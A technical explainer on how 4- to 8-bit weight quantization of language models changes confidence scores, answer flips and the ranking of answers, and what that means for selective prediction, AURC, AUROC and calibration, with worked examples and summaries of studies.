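# Whether lower confidence after weight quantization harms selective prediction and abstention in language models

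## Weight quantization, confidence and answering only when sure

Weight quantization makes a trained language model smaller by storing its parameters, or weights, in fewer bits. Developers usually release a model with 16 bits per weight, called the full-precision model. Quantization replaces each weight with one of a short list of allowed values, so nearly every weight ends up slightly off. A list of 16 values needs only 4 bits per weight, so a model with eight billion weights takes up about 4 gigabytes of memory instead of 16. Text generation usually gets faster too, because a graphics card that produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time is limited mainly by how fast it can read weights from memory. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) found this limit in *AWQ* for a seven-billion-weight Llama 2 model.

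A system that uses selective prediction assigns each answer a number, called its confidence, and gives the answer only if that number passes a threshold. Otherwise it gives no answer or hands the case to someone else. Quantizing the model can change which answers pass the threshold, because rounding the weights also changes the confidence.

### Rounding a group of weights

A quantizer cuts each row of a weight matrix into groups of consecutive weights and rounds every group separately. Khan and Allan Kevin T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, use the plainest version in their experiments on two small models. Take a group whose smallest weight is min and whose largest is max, and allow b bits per weight. The gap between neighbouring allowed values, called the scale, is

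s = (max − min) / (2^b − 1).

Each weight w becomes a whole number q = round((w − min) / s), which lies between 0 and 2^b − 1. When the model runs, the software turns q back into an approximate weight, q × s + min, where min is the offset. Symmetric formats centre the range on zero, so they don't need an offset.

In a made-up group of eight weights quantized to 4 bits, the smallest weight is −0.30 and the largest is 0.45, so the scale is 0.75 / 15 = 0.05.

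| Original weight | (w − min) / s | Stored code q | Weight after rounding | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0.0 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| −0.12 | 3.6 | 4 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| −0.04 | 5.2 | 5 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| 0.01 | 6.2 | 6 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| 0.03 | 6.6 | 7 | 0.05 | +0.02 |
| 0.08 | 7.6 | 8 | 0.10 | +0.02 |
| 0.17 | 9.4 | 9 | 0.15 | −0.02 |
| 0.45 | 15.0 | 15 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

The rounding error is at most half the scale, or 0.025. At 8 bits, the same range has 255 steps instead of 15, so the largest possible error is 17 times smaller. A single large weight makes rounding much less accurate, though. If the last weight were 1.20, the scale would double to 0.10, and the weights −0.04, 0.01 and 0.03 would all round to 0.00.

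Small groups limit that harm, since an outlier spoils only its own group, but every group has to store its own scale and offset. If each of these takes 16 bits, a group of g weights costs b + 32/g bits per weight, a figure that Khan and Allan Kevin T call the effective bits. At 4 bits, groups of 128 come to 4.25 effective bits and groups of 32 to 5. The toy group of eight would cost 8, which defeats the purpose, and typical group sizes run from 32 to 128. The extra storage does buy something. With plain rounding at 4 bits, the smaller of their two models, Qwen3-0.6B, answered 36.8% of multiple-choice questions correctly with groups of 128 and 39.6% with groups of 32, against 49.6% at full precision. (A model of this size is unusually fragile, so the drop is no guide to larger ones.)

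A model file's labeled bit width can differ from its effective bits. In the file format of llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on ordinary computers, a label such as q3_K_M stands for a fixed mix of storage types across the parts of the model. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, found that some files of a half-billion-weight model that are labeled as lower-bit fall back to 4-bit types. Two studies of "3-bit" models may therefore have tested different amounts of rounding.

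### Methods that look at data and methods that do not

Rounding each weight to the nearest allowed value is only the baseline. Data-free methods choose the rounding from the weights alone, while data-aware methods also run a sample of text through the model and try to preserve what its layers compute on that text. Four methods recur in the studies of confidence:

- GPTQ, from Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, is data-aware: it rounds the weights of a layer in order and after each step adjusts those it has not yet rounded, so that the layer's output on the sample stays close to the original.
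- AWQ is data-aware as well: it finds the weight channels that meet the largest inputs, scales them up before rounding and scales their inputs down to match, which shrinks the relative error on the weights that matter most.
- HQQ is data-free: as Basta (2026), in *Towards Green AI*, describes it, the method searches for the scale and offset that best reproduce the original weights, under an error measure that keeps a few outliers from dominating.
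- The software library bitsandbytes is data-free: its 4-bit format, which comes from *QLoRA* (2023), divides each block of weights by the largest absolute value in it and picks the nearest of 16 unevenly spaced levels, chosen to suit weights that follow a bell curve.

Whether quantization uses sample data matters most at low bit widths. *LQ-LoRA* (2023) notes that plain rounding has proved difficult at 4 bits and below, and that newer methods mostly use data. Patodiya reports that three low-bit versions of the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, taken from the public library of Ollama, another program for running models locally, solved none of 164 programming tasks. Patodiya then requantized the same weights with the same mix of storage types, but weighted the rounding errors by statistics from sample text, and the three versions solved between 76 and 113 tasks. However, a smaller model of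 the same family still worked after data-free quantization, so the method alone does not predict the damage.

Quantization papers call the sample text a "calibration set". That has nothing to do with the calibration of confidence, which comes up below.

The largest count of formats for models that people run on their own hardware comes from SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 report on 175,108 publicly reachable Ollama hosts. On those hosts, 4-bit formats made up 72% of the quantizations and 16-bit weights 19%, which leaves at most 9% for 8-bit and all other formats. One 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, appeared on 48% of the hosts. The report covers only machines left exposed to the internet, so these shares may not hold for all local use. By contrast, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes only 4% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main public library of models, to models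 derived by quantization. Among the 66,909 Hugging Face models examined in *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), quantized versions made up 14.7% of the most-liked 10% and 31.1% of the least-liked 80%.

Servers use 8 bits more often than the Ollama figures suggest. *Open Source Model Quantization Strategies* (2026), a guide to two popular serving programs, lists the large Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and R1 at 8 bits, and Kimi K2 Thinking and OpenAI's GPT-OSS at 4. Kimi K2 Thinking's developer trained it with the 4-bit rounding already in place, whereas most of the evidence on confidence concerns models rounded after training. For those models, *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026), a comparison of llama.cpp formats on one eight-billion-weight Llama model, recommends 4 bits as a default and 6 to 8 bits where the model's behaviour must stay close to the original.

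### Where the confidence number comes from

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. On a multiple-choice question, the simplest confidence score is the highest probability among the option letters, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. If the rescaled probabilities for options A to D are 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, the model answers A with confidence 0.70.

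Entropy, −Σ p log p summed over the options, uses the whole distribution. It is zero when one option has all the probability and largest when all the options are equally likely, so low entropy means high confidence. Two predictions can have the same highest probability but different entropies. For example, the highest probability is 0.50 both when a model splits its probability evenly between two options and when it gives one option 0.50 and divides the rest equally among three others. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.69 in the first case and about 1.24 in the second.

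The joint sequence probability of a free-text answer is the product of its token probabilities, which penalizes longer answers. Three tokens at 0.9 each give 0.73, and ten give 0.35. The length-normalized version takes the geometric mean, or equivalently averages the log-probabilities, and gives 0.9 in both cases. The joint score also magnifies small changes in token probability. If rounding lowered each of the ten tokens from 0.90 to 0.88, the joint probability would fall from 0.35 to 0.28, while the normalized score would fall by only 0.02.

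Some systems ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage. This needs no access to token probabilities, but the stated confidence is itself generated text. Others sample several answers and compute semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning. Such scores often tie, and a threshold cannot separate tied answers. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found this in a four-billion-weight Qwen model on trivia questions, where a large cluster of right and wrong answers had a semantic entropy of almost exactly zero.

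### The selective predictor

Letting a classifier decline a case goes back to work on character recognition in the 1950s. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) gave the idea its current form, and *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to neural networks. A selective predictor is a pair of functions (f, g), where f(x) is the answer to question x and g(x) determines whether the predictor gives that answer. If the confidence is at least a threshold t, g(x) = 1 and the predictor answers. Otherwise, g(x) = 0 and it abstains. An operator normally sets t on questions with known answers.

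Two quantities describe how such a system behaves. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, the average of g(x). Selective risk is the error rate among the questions it answers, that is, the number of wrong answers given divided by the number of answers given. Take eight answers in order of confidence:

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage if t is set here | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | right | 12.5% | 0% |
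| 0.93 | right | 25% | 0% |
| 0.88 | right | 37.5% | 0% |
| 0.81 | wrong | 50% | 25% |
| 0.74 | right | 62.5% | 20% |
| 0.62 | right | 75% | 16.7% |
| 0.55 | wrong | 87.5% | 28.6% |
| 0.41 | wrong | 100% | 37.5% |

With t = 0.80 the system answers four questions and gets one wrong, so coverage is 50% and selective risk is 25%. Lowering t to 0.60 raises coverage to 75% and happens to reduce the risk, because both extra answers are right. Plotting the last two columns against each other gives the risk-coverage curve.

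The area under this curve, AURC, is the average risk over all coverages, which here is 0.16. A useless score would have an expected AURC of 0.375, the plain error rate, and a perfect ordering, with all three mistakes ranked last, would have an AURC of 0.10. Operators often care about one point on the curve, the highest coverage that meets a risk target. If this system may err on at most 10% of the answers it gives, it can answer 37.5% of the questions.

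AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The table has 5 × 3 = 15 such pairs, and the right answer has higher confidence in 13 of them, so AUROC is 0.87. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC counts all pairs equally, wherever they fall in the list, which can hide differences that matter for abstention. If the mistakes were ranked fifth, sixth and eighth instead of fourth, seventh and eighth, AUROC would still be 13/15, but the system could then answer half the questions within the 10% target. Phillips and colleagues found this problem with the eight-billion-weight model Ministral on biomedical questions. The entropy-based scores could not bring the error rate down to 15% at any useful coverage, because too many of the mistakes had high confidence.

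A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that, for example, answers with confidence 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. If the toy list is split into two bins at 0.70, the upper bin has a mean confidence of 0.866 and an accuracy of 0.80, the lower bin has 0.527 and 0.333, and ECE is 0.11. Studies commonly use 10 or 15 bins. ECE depends on the confidence values themselves, whereas AUROC and AURC depend only on how those values rank the answers.

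Real confidence scores are usually much weaker than the toy score. Khan and Allan Kevin T ranked the answers of an 8-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B by entropy, and the AUROC was 0.68. The copy's accuracy was 49.6% when it answered every question, 53.7% when it answered only the 80% it was most certain about, and 62.3% when it answered only the most certain half. Even when it answered only half the questions, more than a third of its answers were wrong.

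### Abstaining, deferring and refusing

The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention broadly as any refusal to answer a query. It gives three grounds for abstaining: the question has no good answer, the model is not confident enough in its own answer, or answering would conflict with human values. Selective prediction concerns only the second, so abstaining in this narrower sense means giving no answer because confidence is below the threshold t. Deferring means passing the case to a person or another model, so the quality of the whole system also depends on how well that person or model does. Refusing a harmful request is a different decision, because a model might be quite sure how to make a nerve agent, and a confidence threshold would let that answer through.

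Abstaining and deferring rely on confidence to separate reliable answers from unreliable ones, and studies report that confidence often falls after quantization. The answers can keep the same confidence ranking when this happens, but a threshold of 0.80 set before quantization may no longer select the same ones. If confidence falls on both right and wrong answers, does thresholding still work?

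## What quantization changes: confidence levels and individual answers

In *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* by Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024), quantized models gave less probability to the correct option, but three of the four models with detailed results stayed about as confident as before in the answers they gave. The idea that quantization lowers confidence on right and wrong answers alike goes back to this paper, but it is broader than the paper's results support. Later studies disagree about average confidence, which fell in some models and held steady in others. They agree much more closely that quantization changes many individual answers, even in models whose accuracy stays the same.

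### Less probability on the correct option

Proskurina and colleagues used GPTQ to quantize 13 models from 2022 and 2023 to 4 bits: Mistral-7B, LLaMA-7B, five BLOOM models with 560 million to 7.1 billion weights, and six OPT models with 125 million to 13 billion. The models answered six benchmarks of commonsense reasoning, science facts and reading comprehension, with no solved examples in the prompt. Each model's choice was the candidate answer with the highest joint sequence probability. The reported confidences average about 0.96, which is far too high for the raw joint probability of a whole sentence, so they must have been rescaled to sum to one over the candidates.

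The detailed figures cover four models of about seven billion weights each, tested on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a short text. Each cell below gives the percentage at full precision, then at 4 bits.

| Model | Confidence in the answer given | Confidence when wrong | Probability of the correct ending | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-7.1B | 96.26 → 96.30 | 95.64 → 95.62 | 46.24 → 45.23 | 46.49 → 45.38 |
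| OPT-6.7B | 96.51 → 96.50 | 95.57 → 95.55 | 50.37 → 49.78 | 50.51 → 49.86 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.85 → 96.89 | 95.02 → 95.13 | 61.14 → 59.73 | 61.30 → 59.77 |
| LLaMA-7B | 96.80 → 96.48 | 95.34 → 95.13 | 56.83 → 53.69 | 56.94 → 53.71 |

Only LLaMA clearly fits the paper's caption, which describes the quantized models as "less confident in both correct and wrong predictions", and its confidence fell by just 0.3 points overall and 0.2 points on wrong answers. OPT's confidence changed by 0.01 or 0.02 points, and Mistral's rose slightly on both measures. Only the fall in the probability of the correct ending is statistically significant in all four models.

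A deployed system can't use the probability of the correct ending as its confidence score, because computing it requires knowing the right answer. Its average is also nearly the same as accuracy here. When a model puts almost all its probability on one ending, the correct ending gets close to 1 if the model is right and close to 0 if it is wrong. LLaMA's average probability was 56.83 and its accuracy 56.94 before quantization, and they were 53.69 and 53.71 after it. The two measures also fell by similar amounts in the other models, with Mistral losing 1.41 points of probability and 1.53 of accuracy, and OPT losing 0.59 and 0.65.

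The averages in the table imply that lost accuracy accounts for roughly 3.08 of the 3.14 points by which LLaMA's probability for the correct ending fell. From those averages, its confidence on right answers was about 97.9% before quantization and 97.6% after, and the full-precision model gave the correct ending about 2.5% when it was wrong. If those confidences had stayed the same, the 3.23-point loss of accuracy would still have lowered the probability of the correct ending by 0.0323 × (97.9 − 2.5), or 3.08 points.

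A model that stays just as confident while getting more answers wrong becomes more overconfident. The authors report a general rise in calibration error, but the rise was not consistent. Across the 13 models and six benchmarks, calibration error rose in 48 of 78 cases and fell in 30, mostly by less than two points. LLaMA had the largest changes in both directions, a rise of 4.1 points on HellaSwag and a fall of 7.7 on the yes/no questions of BoolQ.

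### Opposite shifts on right and wrong answers

Selective prediction would suffer more if confidence fell on right answers and rose on wrong ones than if it fell on both. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported the first pattern in *Quantized Can Still Be Calibrated*. They compared Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Qwen2.5-7B with 4-bit versions made by GPTQ and by bitsandbytes, on science questions from ARC-Challenge and everyday questions from CommonsenseQA.

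The models wrote out their answers, and every model then rated the pooled answers from all of them. Because a full-precision model and its quantized copies rated the same answers, changes in the answers did not distort the comparison. The drawback is that each model rated many answers it would not have given, whereas a selective predictor rates only its own.

The study used two kinds of rating. For the first, the authors asked the model whether the answer was correct and divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". For the second, they showed the model some alternative answers and asked it to state its confidence. They scored the ratings with the Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between confidence and correctness (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), and with a measure of their own, the upper bound calibration error:

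UBCE = P(wrong) × E[c | wrong] + P(right) × (1 − E[c | right]).

Here c is the confidence, and E[c | wrong] is its average over wrong answers. The first term covers wrong answers, where the gap between confidence and correctness is c, and the second covers right answers, where the gap is 1 − c. UBCE is therefore the mean absolute gap between confidence and correctness. Its name refers to a proof in the paper that it is an upper bound on both the Brier score and ECE.

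UBCE is a poor guide to calibration, however. A model that is right 70% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its UBCE is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If the same model always gave 1.0, its UBCE would improve to 0.30 while its ECE worsened to 0.30. UBCE also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A calibrated model that gives 0.9 on half the questions and 0.5 on the rest is also right 70% of the time, but its UBCE is 0.34. A rise in UBCE after quantization can therefore mean worse calibration, weaker separation, or both. The Brier score also mixes the two, but it rewards calibrated confidence. The first model would score 0.21 by always giving 0.7 and a worse 0.30 by always giving 1.0.

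The study makes 48 comparisons, covering every combination of three models, two quantizers, two datasets, two kinds of rating and two error measures. The quantized model did worse in 41 of them. That count somewhat overstates the evidence, because both error measures come from the same ratings and the changes differ greatly in size. All 16 of Mistral's changes were within 3% in either direction, while Llama's Brier score for stated confidence on ARC-Challenge rose by 48% under GPTQ. Across all three models, 16 of the 41 increases in error exceeded 5%.

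The evidence that quantization lowers confidence on right answers and raises it on wrong ones is weaker, because neither of the paper's plots shows both shifts in one model. One plot shows the drop on right answers using Llama's yes/no ratings, and the other shows the rise on wrong answers using Qwen's stated confidence.

Zhong and colleagues also computed UBCE for six sizes of Qwen2.5, using stated confidence on ARC. In the smallest model, with 0.5 billion weights, quantization reduced UBCE from 0.666 to 0.482 with GPTQ and to 0.603 with bitsandbytes. In the largest, with 32 billion, quantization barely changed it (0.187 at full precision, 0.184 and 0.189 after quantization). In the seven-billion-weight model, UBCE rose by about a quarter, from 0.357 to 0.441 and 0.449. Yet it changed by less than 2% in the main comparison, which used the same model size, dataset and kind of rating. The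 pool of answers may have differed. Either way, the details of the set-up seem to affect UBCE about as much as quantization does.

### Average confidence in other models

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, measured the probability of the model's most likely answer, averaged over a dataset, which is closer to what a threshold uses. They quantized Phi-2, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and two Qwen2.5 models to 4 and 8 bits with bitsandbytes. The five tasks included HellaSwag, toxic comments and film reviews.

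At 4 bits, average confidence was slightly lower in most cases, but a few drops were much larger. Confidence fell by 13% for Llama-2-7B on toxic comments and by 11% on questions about everyday physics, by 10% for Mistral-7B on HellaSwag, and by 6% for Qwen2.5-7B on film reviews. Some of the lost confidence was appropriate, because Llama's accuracy on toxic comments also fell, by 14%. At lower precision, calibration error tended to fall for Mistral and stayed level or rose for the Qwen models. Singh and Sajjad concluded that quantization causes no substantial change in confidence or calibration.

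Singh and Sajjad's Mistral result is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding by Proskurina and colleagues that Mistral-7B's confidence on HellaSwag rose by 0.04 points after 4-bit quantization. The two studies used different quantizers and scoring methods. Singh and Sajjad limited the model to a single output token, while Proskurina and colleagues compared the probabilities of whole endings. The effect of quantization on average confidence evidently depends on more than the model and bit width.

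In smaller models, confidence can stay level while accuracy drops sharply. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, applied plain rounding to Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B and tested them on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, each with its options in eight different orders. At 4 bits, the 0.6B model's accuracy fell from 49.4% to 35.1%, while its average confidence went from 0.676 to 0.683. The 1.7B model lost 5.6 percentage points of accuracy, and its confidence went from 0.914 to 0.902. At 3 bits, both models' accuracy was close to chance, but confidence rose to 0.767 in the 0.6B model and fell to 0.617 in the 1.7B model.

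Part of the explanation is that the damaged model began to answer by position. At 4 bits, Qwen3-0.6B chose option A 78% of the time, regardless of where the correct answer was. One question asked which items would be most useful at home during a power failure. The full-precision model picked the flashlights and batteries in all four answer orders shown in the paper, while the 4-bit model picked whatever was listed first. An option letter can therefore have a high probability for reasons unrelated to the question.

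### Flips at unchanged accuracy

A flip is a question that the quantized model answers differently from the original model. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They counted only changes between right and wrong answers. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised their multiple-choice counts by 20 to 40%.

Their experiments covered Llama 2 and Yi chat models under six quantization schemes, some of which also rounded the numbers passed between layers. On seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within about two points of the 16-bit model, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. Only 8-bit GPTQ, which rounds just the weights, produced almost no switches.

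Many answers can change after quantization while accuracy stays the same. Dutta and colleagues found that wrong answers change about twice as often as right ones, or more, and that when they change, they become correct more often than chance would predict. This offsets the fact that there are usually more right answers to lose than wrong answers to fix, and that a wrong answer may change to another wrong one.

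Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. Quantization changes 6% of the right answers, making 36 of them wrong. It also changes 15% of the wrong answers, or 60, and 36 of those become right. Accuracy is still 60%, but 96 answers are different. Dutta and colleagues would count only the 72 that switched between right and wrong. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026), which extends the analysis of flips to coding, tool use and mathematics, gives a formula for the change in accuracy. If V of N answers switch between right and wrong, and a share f of those switches are gains, accuracy changes by V(2f − 1)/N. When f is one half, as in this example, accuracy stays the same however large V is.

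Flips are more common on harder tasks and in smaller models. With 4-bit bitsandbytes, 8 to 16% of answers switched between right and wrong on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, compared with 3 to 6% on the easier physics questions of PIQA. For Llama-2-70B at 4 bits, the flip rate was 3 to 8% across tasks. With bitsandbytes at 8 and 4 bits, large models had flip rates of 12 to 30% when they wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems, but only 2 to 4% on trivia questions.

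Khan and Allan Kevin T counted every changed answer, or flip, at several bit widths, including changes from one wrong answer to another. They simulated plain rounding on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, and each copy answered the same 8,398 questions from ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag. The flips below are relative to an 8-bit copy. Quantization groups hold 128 weights unless the table lists another size.

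| Model | Bits | Accuracy | Flips against the 8-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8 | 49.5% | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6 | 49.8% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5 | 47.3% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4 | 36.8% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3 | 24.6% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8 | 67.5% | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6 | 67.6% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5 | 65.1% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 (groups of 32) | 60.8% | 27.8% |

At 6 bits, the smaller model is as accurate as its 8-bit copy but answers about 1,300 of the questions differently. Even the 8-bit copy differs from the 16-bit original on 5.0% of questions. At 3 bits, the share of answers that change is almost the 75% expected from random guessing among four options.

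These rates are much higher than most people who run quantized models will see, because the models are so small and the rounding is so plain. Other changes to the weights can flip answers too. When Khan and Allan Kevin T added random noise to the smaller model's weights, with the same average squared error as the 4-bit rounding, between 45% and 68% of the answers changed, depending on the random draw.

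### Which answers change

An answer flips when another option overtakes the leading one, so flips should be more likely when the top two options are close in probability. For Llama-2-70B on MMLU, Dutta and colleagues found that the average gap between the top two was 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. 4-bit GPTQ changed 3.7% of the model's right answers and 9.5% of its wrong ones. For Llama-2-7B, the figures were 9.3% and 15.3%. The share of changed answers was highest where the gap was small.

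Proskurina and colleagues saw the same tendency in confidence itself. On HellaSwag, quantizing BLOOM-7.1B and OPT-6.7B changed the confidence of initially low-confidence predictions much more than that of confident ones. Average confidence before quantization was above 96%, though, so only a few predictions, at most about 8%, can have started below 55%.

The pattern follows partly from how log-odds convert to probabilities. Suppose a model chooses between two options, and rounding shifts the log-odds by 0.5 against its first choice. An answer at 0.97 falls only to 0.95. An answer at 0.55 falls to 0.43, so the model switches to the other option, with a confidence of 0.57. The original answer has lost 0.12 in probability, but the confidence that would be compared with a threshold has risen slightly. This is one way average confidence can hold steady while individual answers change.

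Quantization can also widen the gap between the top two tokens. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared next-token probabilities on the same text before and after quantization, pruning, random weight noise and other changes to 19 models. Where the top two tokens were close, the changes narrowed the gap about as often as they widened it (the median share of narrowing shifts was 50.4%). Dutta and colleagues also found that token log-probabilities after quantization looked like the original ones with symmetric noise added. If quantization mainly adds noise, there is no general reason for confidence to fall everywhere.

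Felicio also found that the share of tokens whose top choice changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 across the 802 altered copies. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions, or the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. So if quantization moves 4% of the probability on average, the top choice changes on about 4% of tokens. A long answer has many tokens at which it can diverge, which may help explain the high rates on written-out mathematics.

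The link between low confidence and change weakens as quantization does more damage, and eventually reverses. Khan and Allan Kevin T measured how far each copy's option probabilities moved from those of the 8-bit copy. In Qwen3-0.6B at 6 bits, the probabilities moved further on questions where the 8-bit copy was less certain (a rank correlation of 0.41 with its entropy). At 3 bits the correlation was −0.41. When a copy is close to guessing, its probabilities move furthest on questions where the 8-bit copy was confident, because those answers had the most probability to lose.

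Signs of this appear at 4 bits in very small models, even on questions the original model answered confidently. Khan and colleagues looked at the questions that full-precision Qwen3-0.6B answered with the widest gap between its top two options. Reordering the options essentially never changed that model's answers, but the 4-bit version gave different answers in 51% of the pairs of orders.

Larger models also make some new errors with moderate confidence. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on PopQA, a set of factual questions about well-known and obscure subjects. Under mild compression, which included 4-bit GPTQ and light pruning, 22 to 35% of previously correct answers became wrong. Confidence was measured as the length-normalized probability of the answer, refitted to accuracy on a fifth of the questions.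 Under mild to moderate compression, the median confidence on the newly wrong answers was about 0.4 to 0.6, which is high for a dataset on which the full-precision Llama model answers only 26% of the questions correctly. This median was often higher for well-known subjects than for obscure ones, by up to a fifth under 4-bit GPTQ, although several of the Qwen results showed a weaker or opposite pattern.

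## When lower confidence leaves the ranking of answers intact

Lower confidence does no lasting harm to selective prediction if the quantized model gives the same answers as before and ranks them in the same order, because the operator only has to adjust the threshold. Changes to the answers or their ranking do cause harm, and either can happen while average confidence barely changes.

### Why only the order counts

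*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compares two imaginary models that predict stock prices. Model A is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right 40% of the time and reports 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. Model A is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Model B is poorly calibrated, but with a threshold of 0.5 it answers only the 40% of questions it gets right.

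The same reasoning applies to a model before and after quantization. Suppose the full-precision model answers n questions with confidences c₁, …, cₙ, and the quantized model gives the same answers with confidences h(c₁), …, h(cₙ). Here h is a strictly increasing function, so an answer with higher confidence than another before quantization still has higher confidence afterward. The function may lower every confidence, and some much more than others.

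AUROC depends only on how confidence orders each pair of a right and a wrong answer. The same answers are right as before, so the pairs are the same. Their order is also the same, because h(cᵢ) > h(cⱼ) whenever cᵢ > cⱼ, and ties remain ties. AUROC therefore does not change.

The risk-coverage curve does not change either, because h keeps the answers in the same order. For every k, the k most confident answers are the same, and so is their error rate. AURC and the coverage at any risk target therefore also stay the same. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) writes AURC as a formula that uses only the rank of each answer's confidence. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, conclude that an order-preserving recalibration cannot improve a selective predictor.

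Quantization can still change which answers a fixed threshold accepts. The quantized model answers when its confidence h(c) is at least t, which is the same condition as c ≥ h⁻¹(t), where c is the original model's confidence. A threshold of t on the quantized model therefore accepts the same answers as a threshold of h⁻¹(t) on the original. If quantization lowers confidence at t, then h⁻¹(t) is higher than t, so keeping the threshold at t makes the system answer fewer questions, usually with a lower error rate. Setting the threshold to h(t) restores the original behaviour.

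Each assumption in this argument can fail, most obviously the assumption that the answers stay the same, since quantized models change many answers even when their accuracy is unchanged. Answers can also change without quantization. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that samples its output can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. A comparison between two precisions should therefore use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, or average over many samples.

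The argument also requires the same function h to apply to every question. Suppose confidence in a history answer falls from 0.85 to 0.70, while confidence in a geography answer falls from 0.80 to 0.75. The geography answer now ranks higher. A finding that confidence falls on both right and wrong answers therefore does not show how much the ranking changed. Uneven falls can also preserve the order, so observing that quantization changes low-confidence predictions most is not enough to conclude that the ranking gets worse.

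Finally, h has to be strictly increasing, because a function with flat stretches creates ties. Rabanser and Papernot warn against recalibrating by histogram binning because it gives every answer in a bin the same confidence, which makes the choice among them random. Rounding the weights does not in itself round the output probabilities, so ties are a bigger problem for scores based on a few samples, such as the semantic entropy that Phillips and colleagues studied. Some evaluations use a second score to separate tied answers. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), for instance, uses the gap in log-probability between the two most likely options.

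### One thousand questions

Suppose a full-precision model answers 1,000 questions at three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 380 | 20 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| 0.55 | 300 | 165 | 135 |

The model is perfectly calibrated, with an average confidence of 0.785 and an accuracy of 78.5%. With a confidence threshold of 0.75, it answers the top two groups. Coverage is 70%, and 80 of the 700 answers are wrong, so the selective risk is 11.4%. Quantization could change the model in several ways without changing its accuracy.

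If confidence falls evenly, the three levels drop to 0.85, 0.68 and 0.50, and every answer stays in its group. Only the top group still passes the threshold of 0.75, so coverage drops to 40% and risk to 5%. That threshold is now equivalent to an old threshold of about 0.86, by interpolation between the top two levels. Lowering it to 0.60 readmits the middle group and restores the original coverage and risk exactly.

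In a reordering, the answers stay the same but some of them change groups. In this example, 60 right answers drop from the top group to the bottom one, and 60 wrong answers rise from the bottom group to the middle one. The top group now has 340 answers, 20 of them wrong, and the middle group has 360, of which 120 are wrong. Average confidence falls only slightly, from 0.785 to 0.776, and coverage is still 70%. But 140 of the 700 accepted answers are wrong, a risk of 20%, which is barely better than the 21.5% error rate from answering everything. Raising the threshold can bring the risk back under 11.4% only if the system answers just the top group, which cuts coverage to 34%.

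With flips, every confidence stays the same, but 30 right answers in the middle group become wrong and 30 wrong answers in the bottom group become right. Coverage is still 70%, and 110 of the accepted answers are wrong, a risk of 15.7%. If all 60 flips had been in the bottom group, 30 in each direction, the system would have abstained on all of them and the risk would still be 11.4%.

| Model | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC | Coverage at 0.75 | Risk at 0.75 |
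|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.785 | 0% | 0.762 | 70% | 11.4% |
| Even fall | 0.694 | 9.1% | 0.762 | 40% | 5.0% |
| Reordering | 0.776 | 11.1% | 0.631 | 70% | 20.0% |
| Flips | 0.785 | 6.0% | 0.709 | 70% | 15.7% |

The even fall in confidence lowers the average the most, but it is the only change that leaves AUROC intact. Calibration error is no better than average confidence as a warning, because the even fall has a higher ECE than the flips even though a new threshold can repair all its damage. An operator who watched only coverage would notice the even fall at once and miss both harmful changes.

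### Flattening the probabilities

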